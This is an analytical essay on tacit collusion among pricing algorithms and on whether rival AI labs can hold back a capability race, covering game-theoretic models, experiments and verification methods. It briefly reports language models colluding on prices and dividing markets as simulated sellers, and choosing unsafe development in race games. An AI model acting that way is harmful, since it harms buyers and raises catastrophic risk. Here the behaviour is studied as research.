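Pricing algorithms that learn to coordinate with one rival do much worse at first with another. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained algorithms with new partners, the profit gain fell from 85 to about 20 per cent. It then recovered to somewhat below its earlier level, in less than a tenth of the original learning time. This could be a serious problem for a large group. If thirty sellers each replaced their software once a year, a new program would appear every 12 days on average.

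Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, cite a study by Matthias Hettich in which newer algorithms that use a neural network instead of a table began to collude sooner. Friedrich, Pásztor and Ramponi (2024), in *Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets*, trained neural networks to sell simulated airline tickets. These also learned to collude, even though sales ended at departure and a known last day should in theory rule out collusion. The networks played the same market repeatedly against the same opponents, which let them carry learned behavior from one departure to the next.

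Language models may need even less practice, because their training text already contains a lot about pricing and competition. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) cites two 2024 experiments with language models as sellers. The models fixed prices in the experiment by Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, and divided up markets in the one by Lin and colleagues. A demanding test of group size would use ten or thirty such sellers, built by different companies and given different instructions.

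The simulations are also weaker evidence because their sellers use similar algorithms. Calvano and colleagues accept that programs of the same type may coordinate more easily, and thirty independent sellers are less likely than two to have similar programs. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues describe a result by Hansen, Misra and Pai in which two identical deterministic algorithms always try the same price at the same moment, so neither learns what it would earn by undercutting the other. This cannot explain the high prices in the Q-learning markets, where each algorithm experimented independently and lost money when forced to cut its price.

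Dorner (2021) objects more broadly, in *Algorithmic collusion*, that simple simulated markets let researchers use simple algorithms, which avoid many of the problems machine learning runs into in real markets. One such problem, which Calvano and colleagues acknowledge, is that an algorithm cannot distinguish a rival's deviation from a response to cheaper supplies if the rival's costs can change without anyone else knowing.

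### German petrol stations

Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied what happened to the margins of stations that adopted it. A disclosure rule had already made all prices public in real time, so stations could see their rivals' prices without the software. But the software could change how quickly and consistently they acted on those prices.

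No public record shows which stations bought the software, so the researchers inferred it from pricing behaviour. Clark and Ershov (2023), who wrote the paper with two colleagues, explain the method in a summary also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. The researchers looked for abrupt changes in four aspects of a station's pricing: how often it changed its price each day, how fast it responded to rivals, and how it responded to crude oil prices and to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if the sharpest changes in at least two of these fell within four weeks of each other. About 20 per cent of stations met this test, most of them in the summer of 2017.

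Stations that buy new software may also be better managed, which could raise their margins anyway. To allow for this, the researchers estimated the effect from the share of each brand's stations that had adopted the software, since head offices often help pay for new technology. Adoption raised margins by roughly 15 per cent, but only at stations with local competitors. If the software had only predicted demand better, stations without competitors should have gained too.

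In markets with two or three stations, margins rose by almost 40 per cent where every station had adopted pricing algorithms, but did not rise where only some had. A single station without an algorithm was apparently enough to prevent the increase. In Perth, by contrast, the big retailers kept coordinating even though many independents did not take part.

These data provide little evidence about larger groups. If each station had an independent 20 per cent chance of adopting, all the stations would have adopted in 4 per cent of markets with two stations, 0.8 per cent of those with three and one in ten million of those with ten. Stations of the same brand tended to adopt together, so the true shares are probably higher, but ten-station markets in which every station adopted would still be very rare.

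The stations' behaviour is consistent with retaliation. After all the stations in a market had adopted pricing algorithms, each became more likely to respond to a rival's price cut immediately with its own cut, but no more likely to follow a price increase. Faster responses were one of the signs used to identify adoption, so the change in responses to cuts is partly a result of the method. The difference between cuts and increases is more informative.

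Two earlier drafts of the paper, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020) and Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), give different figures, and later work often quotes them.

| Version | Signs of adoption | Stations counted as adopters | Average rise in margins | Rise where every station adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 draft | Two of three within eight weeks | 30% | 9% | 28% (two stations) |
| 2021 draft | Two of three within four weeks | 30% | 9% | 38% (two stations) |
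| Final version | Two of four within four weeks | 20% | 15% | Almost 40% (two or three stations) |

The final version's figures are the ones to use, and the two percentages in each row measure different effects. For example, Friedrich and colleagues write that algorithmic pricing raised German fuel retailers' margins by 38 per cent, but that figure applies only to markets with two stations that both adopted it. The final estimate for adopters in general is about 15 per cent.

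In the 2021 draft, Assad and colleagues also found that margins began to rise only about a year after both stations in a market had adopted the software, which they took as a sign that it was learning to collude. A year has fewer than 9,000 hours, so software that changed prices every hour would have learned in about a hundredth as many price changes as the simulated algorithms needed. That is plausible because vendors first train their software on past prices and sales.

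### When firms can take back control

A firm that doubts its algorithm can switch it off or replace it, but in the simulations a better algorithm would have gained very little. Calvano and colleagues calculated the most profitable response to each trained algorithm and found that its rival already earned, on average, within about 0.2 per cent of the profit from that response. A firm might still abandon its algorithm, because people do not always choose the most profitable option.

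Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025), in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, put 300 laboratory participants in markets with two sellers and a monopoly price of 4. A third of them set prices themselves, another third could delegate pricing to an algorithm for a whole game, and the rest could ask it for recommendations and override them. The algorithm charged 4, dropped to 1 after a rival undercut it, and returned to 4 once both sellers had charged 1. A seller who undercut it earned 180 in the first round and at most 30 in the second, compared with 240 for two rounds at 4.

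Between 45 and 86 per cent of participants used the algorithm, depending on the game and on whether they could override it, but use fell as they gained experience. Some participants repeatedly overrode its recommendations, and some undercut rivals who used it. By the last of the five games, prices were lower in both groups with access to the algorithm than in the group without it. The algorithm would have kept prices at the monopoly level if both sellers had used it without ever overriding it.

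This problem would be worse in larger groups. Even at the highest rate of use, 86 per cent, every seller would use the algorithm in 74 per cent of pairs but only 22 per cent of groups of ten. Real firms may interfere with the algorithms less than the participants did. Clark and Ershov report that, according to software developers, a large majority of their clients let the algorithms run without human intervention.

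### Removing the retaliation

If retaliation keeps prices high, a program that cannot retaliate should bring them down. Sivachandran and Paleja propose a training method called CURB, which subtracts a penalty from an algorithm's reward whenever the algorithm behaves differently after a rival's price cut than it does otherwise. CURB also adds invented experiences to the training, in which the algorithm undercuts its rivals and none of them respond.

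In the same kind of market that Calvano and colleagues used, CURB cut the profit gain of two Q-learning sellers from 88 per cent to less than 1 per cent. Used alone, the penalty only partly reduced collusion, and the invented experiences hardly reduced it. With three sellers, the penalty that had worked for two was too weak, but a penalty two and a half times as large brought the profit gain close to zero.

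The mathematical guarantee covers only two sellers, and it does not ensure competitive prices, because two algorithms that ignored each other could still both charge the monopoly price all the time. The invented experiences are meant to prevent this, but Sivachandran and Paleja have only experimental evidence that they work. A firm also has little reason to install software that lowers its own profit unless a regulator or a trading platform requires it.

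### High prices without retaliation

Even a successful ban on retaliation might not prevent high prices. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that two sellers can reach high prices without a threat in either algorithm. The first seller in their model uses a "no-regret" algorithm, which in the long run earns about as much as the best fixed price would have. The second then chooses its own pricing strategy.

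Suppose buyers will pay up to €100 and production costs nothing. The second seller ignores its rival and charges either €100 or €50 each round, chosen at random with equal probability. If the first seller charges €99, it makes the sale in half the rounds and averages €49.50. If it charges €49, it makes every sale but averages only €49. Its algorithm therefore settles on €99. The second seller sells at €50 in the other rounds and averages €25. Both earn much more than they would under competition, and buyers pay about €75 on average.

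Neither seller monitors the other for cheating. The second never looks at its rival's price, and the first uses price information only to work out which price earns most. The second could earn more for a while by always charging €98, but the first seller's algorithm would gradually learn to undercut that price, only because undercutting would be more profitable.

Faster detection of deviations would not help sustain this kind of pricing, so some high prices that seem to result from AI monitoring may have another cause. The result applies to two sellers and depends on them using different methods. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues show that when both use common no-regret algorithms in a market where the cheapest seller takes every buyer, prices fall to the competitive level.

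### One program for many sellers

Separate algorithms have to learn how the others set prices, but a vendor that supplies many sellers can coordinate all their prices. Harrington (2024) calls petrol a natural market for such vendors because stations may change their prices several times a day and the patterns are complicated. Assad and colleagues report that the Danish vendor a2i Systems advertised its software to several German brands. Clark and Ershov cannot tell which stations used the same program, so shared software may account for some of the rise in German margins. They recommend that authorities conduct a census of pricing software to find out.

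A shared vendor could help with the two problems that faster monitoring leaves largely unsolved. It can choose the common price, so sellers don't have to find a focal point, and it can raise everyone's price at the same time, so no seller loses customers by going first. It also sees which clients ignore its recommendations. Clark and Ershov compare the vendor to the hub of a wheel and the sellers to its spokes. In 2024, the US government made a similar allegation against RealPage, whose software recommends apartment rents. Dorner doubted that self-learning algorithms could yet collude in real markets, but thought that shared pricing software might already justify new laws.

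Some evidence comes from markets where the clients are buyers. In online advertising, many advertisers leave their bidding to an intermediary. Assad and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Decarolis and Rovigatti, which found that competing advertisers paid less when they used the same intermediary, at the expense of the platform that sold the advertisements.

When sellers share pricing software, the relevant number in the benchmark is the number of decision-makers rather than the number of sellers. If thirty petrol stations leave their prices to three vendors, and each vendor maximises its clients' joint profit, the market has three decision-makers. Three decision-makers can sustain a high price even if they respond to price cuts much more slowly than thirty would have to, so many more sellers may coordinate without any improvement in monitoring.

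This works less well if some stations stay outside. In the price game with a δ of 0.95, a decision-maker will undercut the others unless it gets at least 5 per cent of the joint profit. Thirty independent stations with equal shares would get only 3.3 per cent each, so they undercut each other. If twenty of them join one vendor, the ten outsiders still need 5 per cent each, which leaves half of the profit for the vendor's clients, or 2.5 per cent each. The clients would earn more than before, when they earned nothing, but each would earn twice as much by leaving the vendor while the others stayed.

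## Does the same logic hold for a race between AI labs?

A petrol station that undercuts its rivals for a day gains a day's sales, but it loses its advantage once they respond. If a frontier lab, a company that develops the most capable AI models, secretly speeds up its research for three months, it keeps the better model and can use it to speed up the next round of research. When the other labs find out, they can stop holding back too, but they cannot take away its three-month lead.

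In a race, most of the reward may go to whichever lab first reaches some level of capability, so even a short lead could be worth more than continued restraint. Labs can also keep secrets more easily than sellers can. A seller has to tell at least some customers about a discount, but a lab can train a model and use it internally for months before outsiders learn it exists.

The race may also end, and retaliation deters a lab only if it still has something to lose afterwards. A lab that expects its sprint to settle the race has little reason to fear the response. A known last day undermines restraint among petrol stations for the same reason, but a lab that abandons restraint can bring about the last day itself.

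The danger of an accident gives labs a reason for restraint, because a disaster caused by hurried development, such as a loss of control over a powerful model, would harm every lab, including the one that sprinted. But this danger also makes retaliation less credible, because labs that respond to a sprint by racing again endanger themselves. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival countries that pause AI development. In the model, a country that catches the other cheating restarts its own programme only if regaining its strategic position is worth more than the extra cost and danger.

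### A secret sprint

The following example is invented for illustration and does not come from a published model. Suppose n labs are all holding back, and each has an equal chance of winning a prize worth V. Each lab can therefore expect V/n. One of them considers a secret sprint. With probability p, it wins outright before the others respond. Otherwise they notice and start racing too, and everyone's chances are equal again. In both cases, racing destroys a share ρ of the prize's expected value, because hurried work makes a disaster more likely. The sprinter can then expect

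(1 − ρ)(p + (1 − p)/n)V.

Restraint is in each lab's interest if V/n is at least this large, which simplifies to

n ≤ 1 + ρ/((1 − ρ)p).

The table shows the largest number of labs that can hold back.

| Share of value that racing destroys (ρ) | p = 0.25 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | None | 2 | 6 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 3 | 13 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 11 | 51 |

A shorter response lag lowers p, because the sprinter has less time to build a decisive lead. Suppose a sprinting lab has the same small chance of winning outright in each month that it goes unnoticed. If p is 0.1 with a lag of six months, it will be 0.02 with a lag of about five weeks. With ρ at 0.2, this faster response raises the limit from 3 labs to 13. For short lags, halving the lag roughly doubles the limit, as it does for sellers in the price game. But the limit is much lower for labs than for sellers. At a discount rate of 10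 per cent a year, a five-week lag would allow about 100 sellers to hold a price.

The relationship could instead have a threshold. If a lab needs a three-month head start to win outright, any response within three months reduces p to zero, and any number of labs could hold back. Cutting the lag from two years to one might then achieve little, because the response would still come too late.

Real labs also differ in their chances of winning the prize. With ρ at 0.2 and p at 0.1, a lab will hold back only if its chance is at least 29 per cent. Three labs with chances of 50, 30 and 20 per cent would therefore fail to coordinate, because the weakest would sprint, whereas three equal labs would succeed. The example also ignores false alarms, which could restart the race when nobody had cheated, and it assumes that p stays the same as the group grows, though a sprinter might find it harder to outrun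 twelve rivals than two. The limits of 3 and 13 also assume that a successful sprint is as dangerous as a resumed race. If it carried no extra danger, they would fall to 2 and 10.

### How quickly must rivals respond?

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines the effect of the lag more rigorously for two firms. In its model, safety research advances at a steady speed, and the firms can develop their AI models faster than that. Disaster becomes possible once the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, and it ends both firms' profits. The firms can avoid disaster by pacing, which means developing only as fast as safety research advances. Each firm sees the other's internal progress after a fixed lag and races if it discovers that the other has raced.

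A shorter monitoring lag helps the firms sustain pacing only when racing is moderately dangerous. If the danger is low, they cannot sustain pacing even with a very short lag, because each would earn more if both raced. If it is high enough, they can sustain pacing with any lag, because neither wants to race even when the other cannot see it. In between, they can sustain pacing only if the lag is below a certain length. With a constant disaster rate, this maximum lag rises from zero at the bottom of the middle range to infinity at the top. Even in this range, faster monitoring does not guarantee restraint, because racing by both firms remains an equilibrium at every lag.

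The time available to respond to cheating can also shrink. In Gan's two-country model, the follower starts six months behind. It would need 12 months to catch up if it cheated at the start of the pause, because it makes most of its early progress by copying the leader and has less to copy as the gap closes. But both countries' compute (their chips and the data centres and electricity that run them) keeps growing during the pause. A follower that waited a year before cheating would need only 8.6 months, and one that waited two years would need 5.7. A monitoring system that took ten months to detect cheating would be fast enough at first but too slow a year later.

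Competing labs may have less time than this, because they are often more alike than Gan's two countries. A follower six months behind the leader, but with as much compute, would catch up 4.4 months after the start.

Detection does not have to be reliable to deter cheating. With the payoffs Gan uses, a 32 per cent chance of catching the follower in time is enough. Maintaining that chance costs more as the time to respond shrinks, and the two countries eventually prefer racing to paying for it. In the main example, they can sustain the pause for 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend this to 31.8 months, and doubling it would make the pause unsustainable from the start. Gan chose the payoffs and costs for illustration, so the direction of the effect is more informative than the exact durations. The model also assumes that overtaking a paused leader is decisive, although in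 the same calculations a leader that restarted on schedule after 36 months would still finish first.

With perfect monitoring, the number of firms may not matter. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), firms advance at a fixed speed and choose when to stop for good. Beyond a certain level of technology, a firm would rather stop if its rivals did too. A firm still racing alone at that level would stop. When two are left, each knows that if it stops, the other will see this and stop too, so neither needs to continue. Fudenberg and Koh prove this for two firms and note that the argument extends to any number. But if each of two firms learns that the other has stopped only after a long delay, both may race until disaster strikes. The argument also depends on firms stopping permanently. A lab that pauses can usually start again, so its rivals have to keep watching it.

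### What another lab adds

These models do not address how fast a larger group of labs would race if none held back. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) calculates this for up to five labs. Its model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field.

Each lab decides what share of its compute to use for making its models more capable. It uses another 5 per cent for safety research and the rest to serve customers. Compute doubles every six months, but a lab has to quadruple its research compute to double its pace. Safety knowledge accumulates over time, so a slower lab knows more about safety when it reaches each level of capability. It is also exposed for longer to the dangers of the models it already has.

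A catastrophe at any lab destroys every lab's stake. If none occurs, the labs compete for a commercial prize, and each month of head start improves a lab's odds against a given rival by about 8 per cent. A lab accepts another month of delay only if that month removes enough danger. Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, the monthly risks of catastrophe added up over the takeoff period. For N labs acting separately, a month of delay must reduce it by at least

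Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a head start helps, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. If a common rule sets the pace for all of them, the required reduction is only r, because nobody gains or loses a head start and the labs together bear the whole danger.

For three labs, the required reduction is 8.3 per cent a month when they race and 0.25 per cent a month under a common rule. About 7.5 percentage points of the difference come from competition for the prize. The remaining half a point arises because each lab counts only a third of the danger its own research creates.

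| Case | Compute spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

Adding a lab makes each lab race harder, because each faces one more rival for the prize and takes into account a smaller share of the danger it creates. This holds in the table, where labs that choose the same pace create the same total danger however many there are. If each lab instead adds its own danger, competitive pressure peaks at three labs, and labs in a larger group may slow down. Total risk still rises with each added lab in the cases Gan calculates, from one lab to five.

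As the number of labs grows, they therefore have more to gain from a shared slow pace, but each also has a stronger reason to break it. Gan's model cannot show which effect matters more for tacit coordination, because each lab chooses one research share and keeps it throughout, so no lab can retaliate against another. The 69-month figure assumes that labs choose their pace together, and each would speed up again if only a promise held it back.

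One lab also achieves little by slowing down alone. If one of the three adopts the slow pace, the other two reduce their research share only from 50 to 35 per cent. The probability of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent, and this fall is about a quarter of what a common rule would achieve.

Open source has a much larger effect in this model. Suppose every lab publishes its capability findings immediately, so they all work from the same frontier. No lab can get ahead, so there is no contest for the prize. Any lab that speeds up also speeds up all the others, so it has to weigh the whole danger against all the time saved. The labs then slow to the coordinated pace without monitoring one another or threatening to retaliate. In practice, though, labs publish with a delay, which gives the publisher a head start. They can also keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read whatever they publish.

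Safety spending does not slow the race in the same way. If every lab spends 25 per cent of its compute on safety instead of 5 per cent, racing labs raise their capability research from 50 to 75 per cent, and the risk falls only to 54 per cent, compared with 4 per cent under a common rule with the same safety spending. Gan expects the White House accord of September 2026, which audits safety but sets no limit on speed, to leave the race as fast as before. So if labs checked only one another's safety commitments, development might speed up even while everyone kept them.

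The exact numbers rest on assumptions that are hard to test. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that three racing labs would spend half their compute on capability research and then chose κ to produce that result. If the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, no value of κ produces it. A lab's payoff also excludes revenue from customers, which in practice could encourage the lab either to slow down and serve more customers or to release better models sooner.

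Gan also gives results for a less dangerous race, in which the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent. These two cases suggest values of ρ for the secret sprint. In the dangerous case, after discounting, racing destroys about 70 per cent of what a lab could expect at the coordinated pace. With p at 0.1, as many as 24 labs could hold back. In the less dangerous case, racing destroys about 16 per cent, and at most two labs could hold back. The number of labs that can hold back therefore depends at least as much on how dangerous they think racing is as on how fast they can respond. Labs may also disagree about the danger, and a single lab that considers disaster unlikely has a low ρ and may sprint even if all the others are afraid to.

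### When knowing more raises the risk

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a reason to doubt that labs should know more about one another. In its model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and µ, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended instead of causing a disaster. Another parameter, enmity, measures how much each team minds losing. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

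Armstrong and colleagues compare races in which teams know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's. The table shows the results of their formulas for teams with an enmity of 1 and a µ of 2, which makes differences in capability up to twice as important as differences in safety.

| Teams | Risk if teams know nobody's capability | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if all know everyone's |
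|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 10 | 80% | 82% | 82% |

A team that doesn't know where it stands chooses an average safety level. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leading team is only as careful as its lead allows. With a lead of 0.9, it can choose a safety level of 0.9 and still win, but with a lead of 0.1, it chooses a safety level of 0.1 and accepts a 90 per cent chance of disaster. Larger groups are more dangerous partly because the two most capable teams are usually closer together.

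Adding teams can instead lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. With an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 6, the risk falls from 2.1 per cent with two teams to 0.5 per cent with five. Only weak teams cut corners under these conditions, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

The teams in the model choose their safety levels once, and nobody can punish a team for choosing a low one. The model therefore shows the effect of information about rivals when no threat of retaliation restrains the teams. That information is about capability, and knowing whether a rival has kept a promise could have a different effect.

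### Races with people and language models

Two experiments from 2026 tested how players respond to each kind of information. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) had people play in pairs. In each round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each one.

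*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), a later study that gave the same game to language models, sets out the payoffs in full. The player who was ahead at the end won a prize of 100, and tied players shared it. A winner who had played Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

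A very small lead therefore greatly increased a player's expected earnings. In a race of nine rounds, the average length, two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 each. A player who chose Unsafe just once could expect to earn about 99 if the other did not respond, even at the highest level of risk.

Fernández Domingos and Han expected a higher maximum risk to make people more careful, but found no difference between maximum risks of 60 and 90 per cent. People's general attitude to risk, measured separately, did not predict their choices either. The rival's previous choice was a better predictor. In an analysis of 338 participants, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 80 per cent higher after the rival had chosen Unsafe. Tacit coordination relies on this kind of response, but the same response can also spread unsafe behaviour from one player to the other.

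The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, but this effect was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. The researchers also had not planned these analyses before seeing the data. The setbacks hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment did not reproduce a disaster that harms everyone.

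Pham and colleagues extended the game to three, four and five companies, each run by a copy of the same language model. They ran 180 such races, with 6,120 decisions in total, using two small OpenAI models.

| Companies | Unsafe choices, GPT-5-nano | Unsafe choices, GPT-5.4-nano |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.2% | 83.7% |
| 4 | 26.8% | 87.0% |
| 5 | 21.9% | 84.0% |

Neither model became steadily more or less safe as the group grew, and the difference between the models was much larger than any difference between group sizes. The effect of adding a competitor can't be isolated from these results, because the payoffs also changed with group size. When everyone chose Safe, each company earned 0.33 per round in a group of three, earned nothing in a group of four, and lost 0.2 in a group of five. The data also included no two-company races under matching conditions.

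Without instructions about its attitude to risk, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe in 20 per cent of decisions when it was leading or tied for the lead, and in 33 per cent when it was last. GPT-5.4-nano did so in 84 and 87 per cent, respectively. When Pham and colleagues told GPT-5-nano to act as a more risk-tolerant executive, leaders chose Unsafe more often than companies in last place. This may be because Unsafe choices had put those companies in the lead.

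The models also differed in how they responded to rivals. In the two-player game, the rival's last move was the best predictor of the next choice for people and for Claude Sonnet 5, but it predicted very little for GPT-5-nano. Some models may not have understood the game. Pham and colleagues found that another small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time. These results are weak evidence about how real labs would behave. Neither experiment varied how well players could see one another, so neither tested whether better monitoring helps.

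### Seeing a breach and seeing a lead

The petrol stations can tell directly from a rival's price whether it is holding back. Labs may be able to see that a rival is ahead without knowing whether it broke a commitment by secretly speeding up, or kept all its commitments and had a better idea.

Evidence of a breach supports restraint, because the sooner labs detect a sprint, the less time the sprinter has to win. But evidence of a lead can undermine restraint even when nobody has cheated. Suppose three labs each think they have a one-in-three chance of the prize, with ρ at 0.2 and p at 0.1. All three hold back. Software then reveals how far each has got, which puts their chances at 50, 30 and 20 per cent. The third lab is now below the 29 per cent it needs to keep holding back, so it sprints. It might still hold back if being behind also made a successful sprint less likely.

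A visible lead does not always provoke a race. In the pacing equilibrium of Fudenberg and Koh, a firm that is behind races to catch up, and the leader may wait for it if the danger is high enough. Both firms then continue at the pace of safety research. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress before releasing a model. One way to do so is to host an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with lasting, employee-like access to the company.

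When firms barely trust each other, a modest improvement in monitoring can also backfire, even if a larger one would help. In one example from Fudenberg and Koh's model of permanent stopping, each firm thinks there is about an 8 per cent chance that its rival would ever stop, and a continuing race leads to disaster after one period on average. If news of a stop takes more than about 2.3 periods to arrive, two firms willing to stop can stop at the same moment, because waiting for proof would be too dangerous. If it takes between 0.6 and 2.3 periods, each prefers to race until it has proof that the other has stopped, so neither stops. If the news arrives faster still, a firm is willing to stop first, because a rival that is willing to stop will soon follow.

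Labs could try to separate information about compliance from information about progress by having an evaluator report only whether each lab has kept a shared commitment. This is easier when the commitment is to run certain safety tests than when it is to stay below a certain level of capability. If the evaluator reports that a lab has exceeded a capability limit, the other labs also learn that it has reached that level.

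## What can AI labs observe about one another?

Rivals learn of a lab's model release the same day and know which lab made it, but the work behind it was done months earlier. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that labs often use a model internally long before they release it. A lab could therefore keep a promise to delay a release while using the unreleased model to help build its successor.

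Labs might also coordinate on safety tests, internal use of models, training compute or the share of research they leave to AI. The table gives rough answers on what labs can observe about each, with delays based on cases from 2026.

| Conduct | What reveals it | How soon rivals can know | How a lab can hide it | Cost of watching one more lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public release | The launch itself | The same day, but months after the work | Use the model only internally | Almost nothing |
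| Published safety tests | The lab's reports and outside reviews | When the lab publishes, or three to four months later for a review | Leave out tests or word the results vaguely | Hours to read, weeks to check |
| Use of models inside the company | Staff, incidents and embedded evaluators | Two to three months | Keep some systems or staff away from evaluators | A team on site |
| Training compute | Satellite images, power use and chip records | During construction, though its use may stay hidden | Rent chips or spread a training run over several sites | Little for images, inspectors at every site for more |
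| Share of research done by AI | Internal records, interviews and company filings | About three months | Redact figures or choose a flattering measure | A team on site |

Nearly all of this evidence identifies the lab, except evidence about compute, because an image of a data centre may show who owns the building but not who is renting the chips. It is therefore much easier to tell which lab has deviated than which of thirty petrol stations has, but deviations take longer to detect.

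### Releases and safety reports

Rivals who watch only releases can misjudge how fast a lab is moving. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks in 2026 and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), someone who looked only at public models could have argued that the pace had not changed apart from one jump, but adding the scores of unreleased models made that argument untenable.

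A lab chooses when to publish its safety reports and how to word them. In August 2026, Anthropic reported publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and it thought the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator. The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at AI doubling the pace of progress, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*.

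Outside reviews can correct such impressions, but they take time. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers models as they stood on 15 July and came out on 5 November, 16 weeks later. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July but thought the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold. Rivals planning to respond to that warning would have received it almost four months late. An earlier METR review (2026), of Anthropic's February report, came out in May, about three months after the report's date.

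### Chips and data centres

Compute is easier to observe than a lab's other inputs. The United Nations' *Verification of frontier AI* (2025) explains that large-scale development takes many physical chips, which outsiders can detect and measure, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) lists ways to look for chips without the owner's permission, including satellite images that show buildings and heat, records of power use, customs data, large financial transactions and whistleblowers.

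These methods reveal how much capacity a lab has better than how the lab uses it. The same data centre might be answering customers' questions or training a secret model. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, conclude that without cooperation, states can follow the broad shape of one another's investments in chips and power, but not the details of their computations. Power use is unlikely to show what a data centre is doing. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expect that a determined operator could disguise a training run.

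Physical inspections would show more, and Scher and Thiergart consider them technically possible already. Operators would declare their data centres, inspectors would count a random sample of the chips, and cameras would make sure none were removed. A registry of who owns each chip and where it is could be ready within a year. They prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for hidden data centres, because fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced chips. A search might find a site with more than 50,000 chips but could easily miss smaller ones.

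Chips could also report their location by timing signals to servers around the world. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought this was at least two years away, because anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location. A tamper-proof device fitted next to existing chips might take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and install.

One proposal for checking what a lab's chips are doing, once their location is known, is to account for their time. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. The operator gives inspectors a list of its jobs, and they rerun a sample in a data centre that both sides trust. If the confirmed jobs took 7 million chip-hours, the remaining 200,000 would be too few for a secret training run that needed a million. But five such data centres would together have a million unexplained chip-hours, and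 labs are getting better at spreading one run over several sites, so inspectors might have to watch even fairly small data centres. Another option is to limit how much data can flow between small groups of chips, so that the groups can serve customers but cannot efficiently train a large model together.

Most of these tools are not ready. In 2025, Harack and colleagues judged that nobody could yet verify compliance with rules about what data centres compute, though five years of serious effort would probably make it possible. Both reports assume that the cheater is a state with billions to spend on hiding its work, so their estimates may be too pessimistic for companies. But labs lack the spy satellites and intelligence services that states can use to check on rivals.

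Even perfect records of compute would not show some of the most important progress. Cotra describes a model's capability as the product of training compute and "compute multipliers", improvements that get more out of the same chips. If better software doubles efficiency, a lab can train an equally capable model with half the compute. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the reason for Anthropic's acceleration, so a rival that tracked only compute would already have missed that acceleration.

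### Evaluators inside the labs

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposed that every frontier lab host embedded evaluators. He compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks and called hosting them the key step for verifying any promise to slow down. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had begun to receive employee-like access. Six METR employees got company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

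METR's study of Anthropic shows how much an observer can learn with access inside a lab. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR committed the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to the study between 12 August and 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Most of this information could not have come from satellites.

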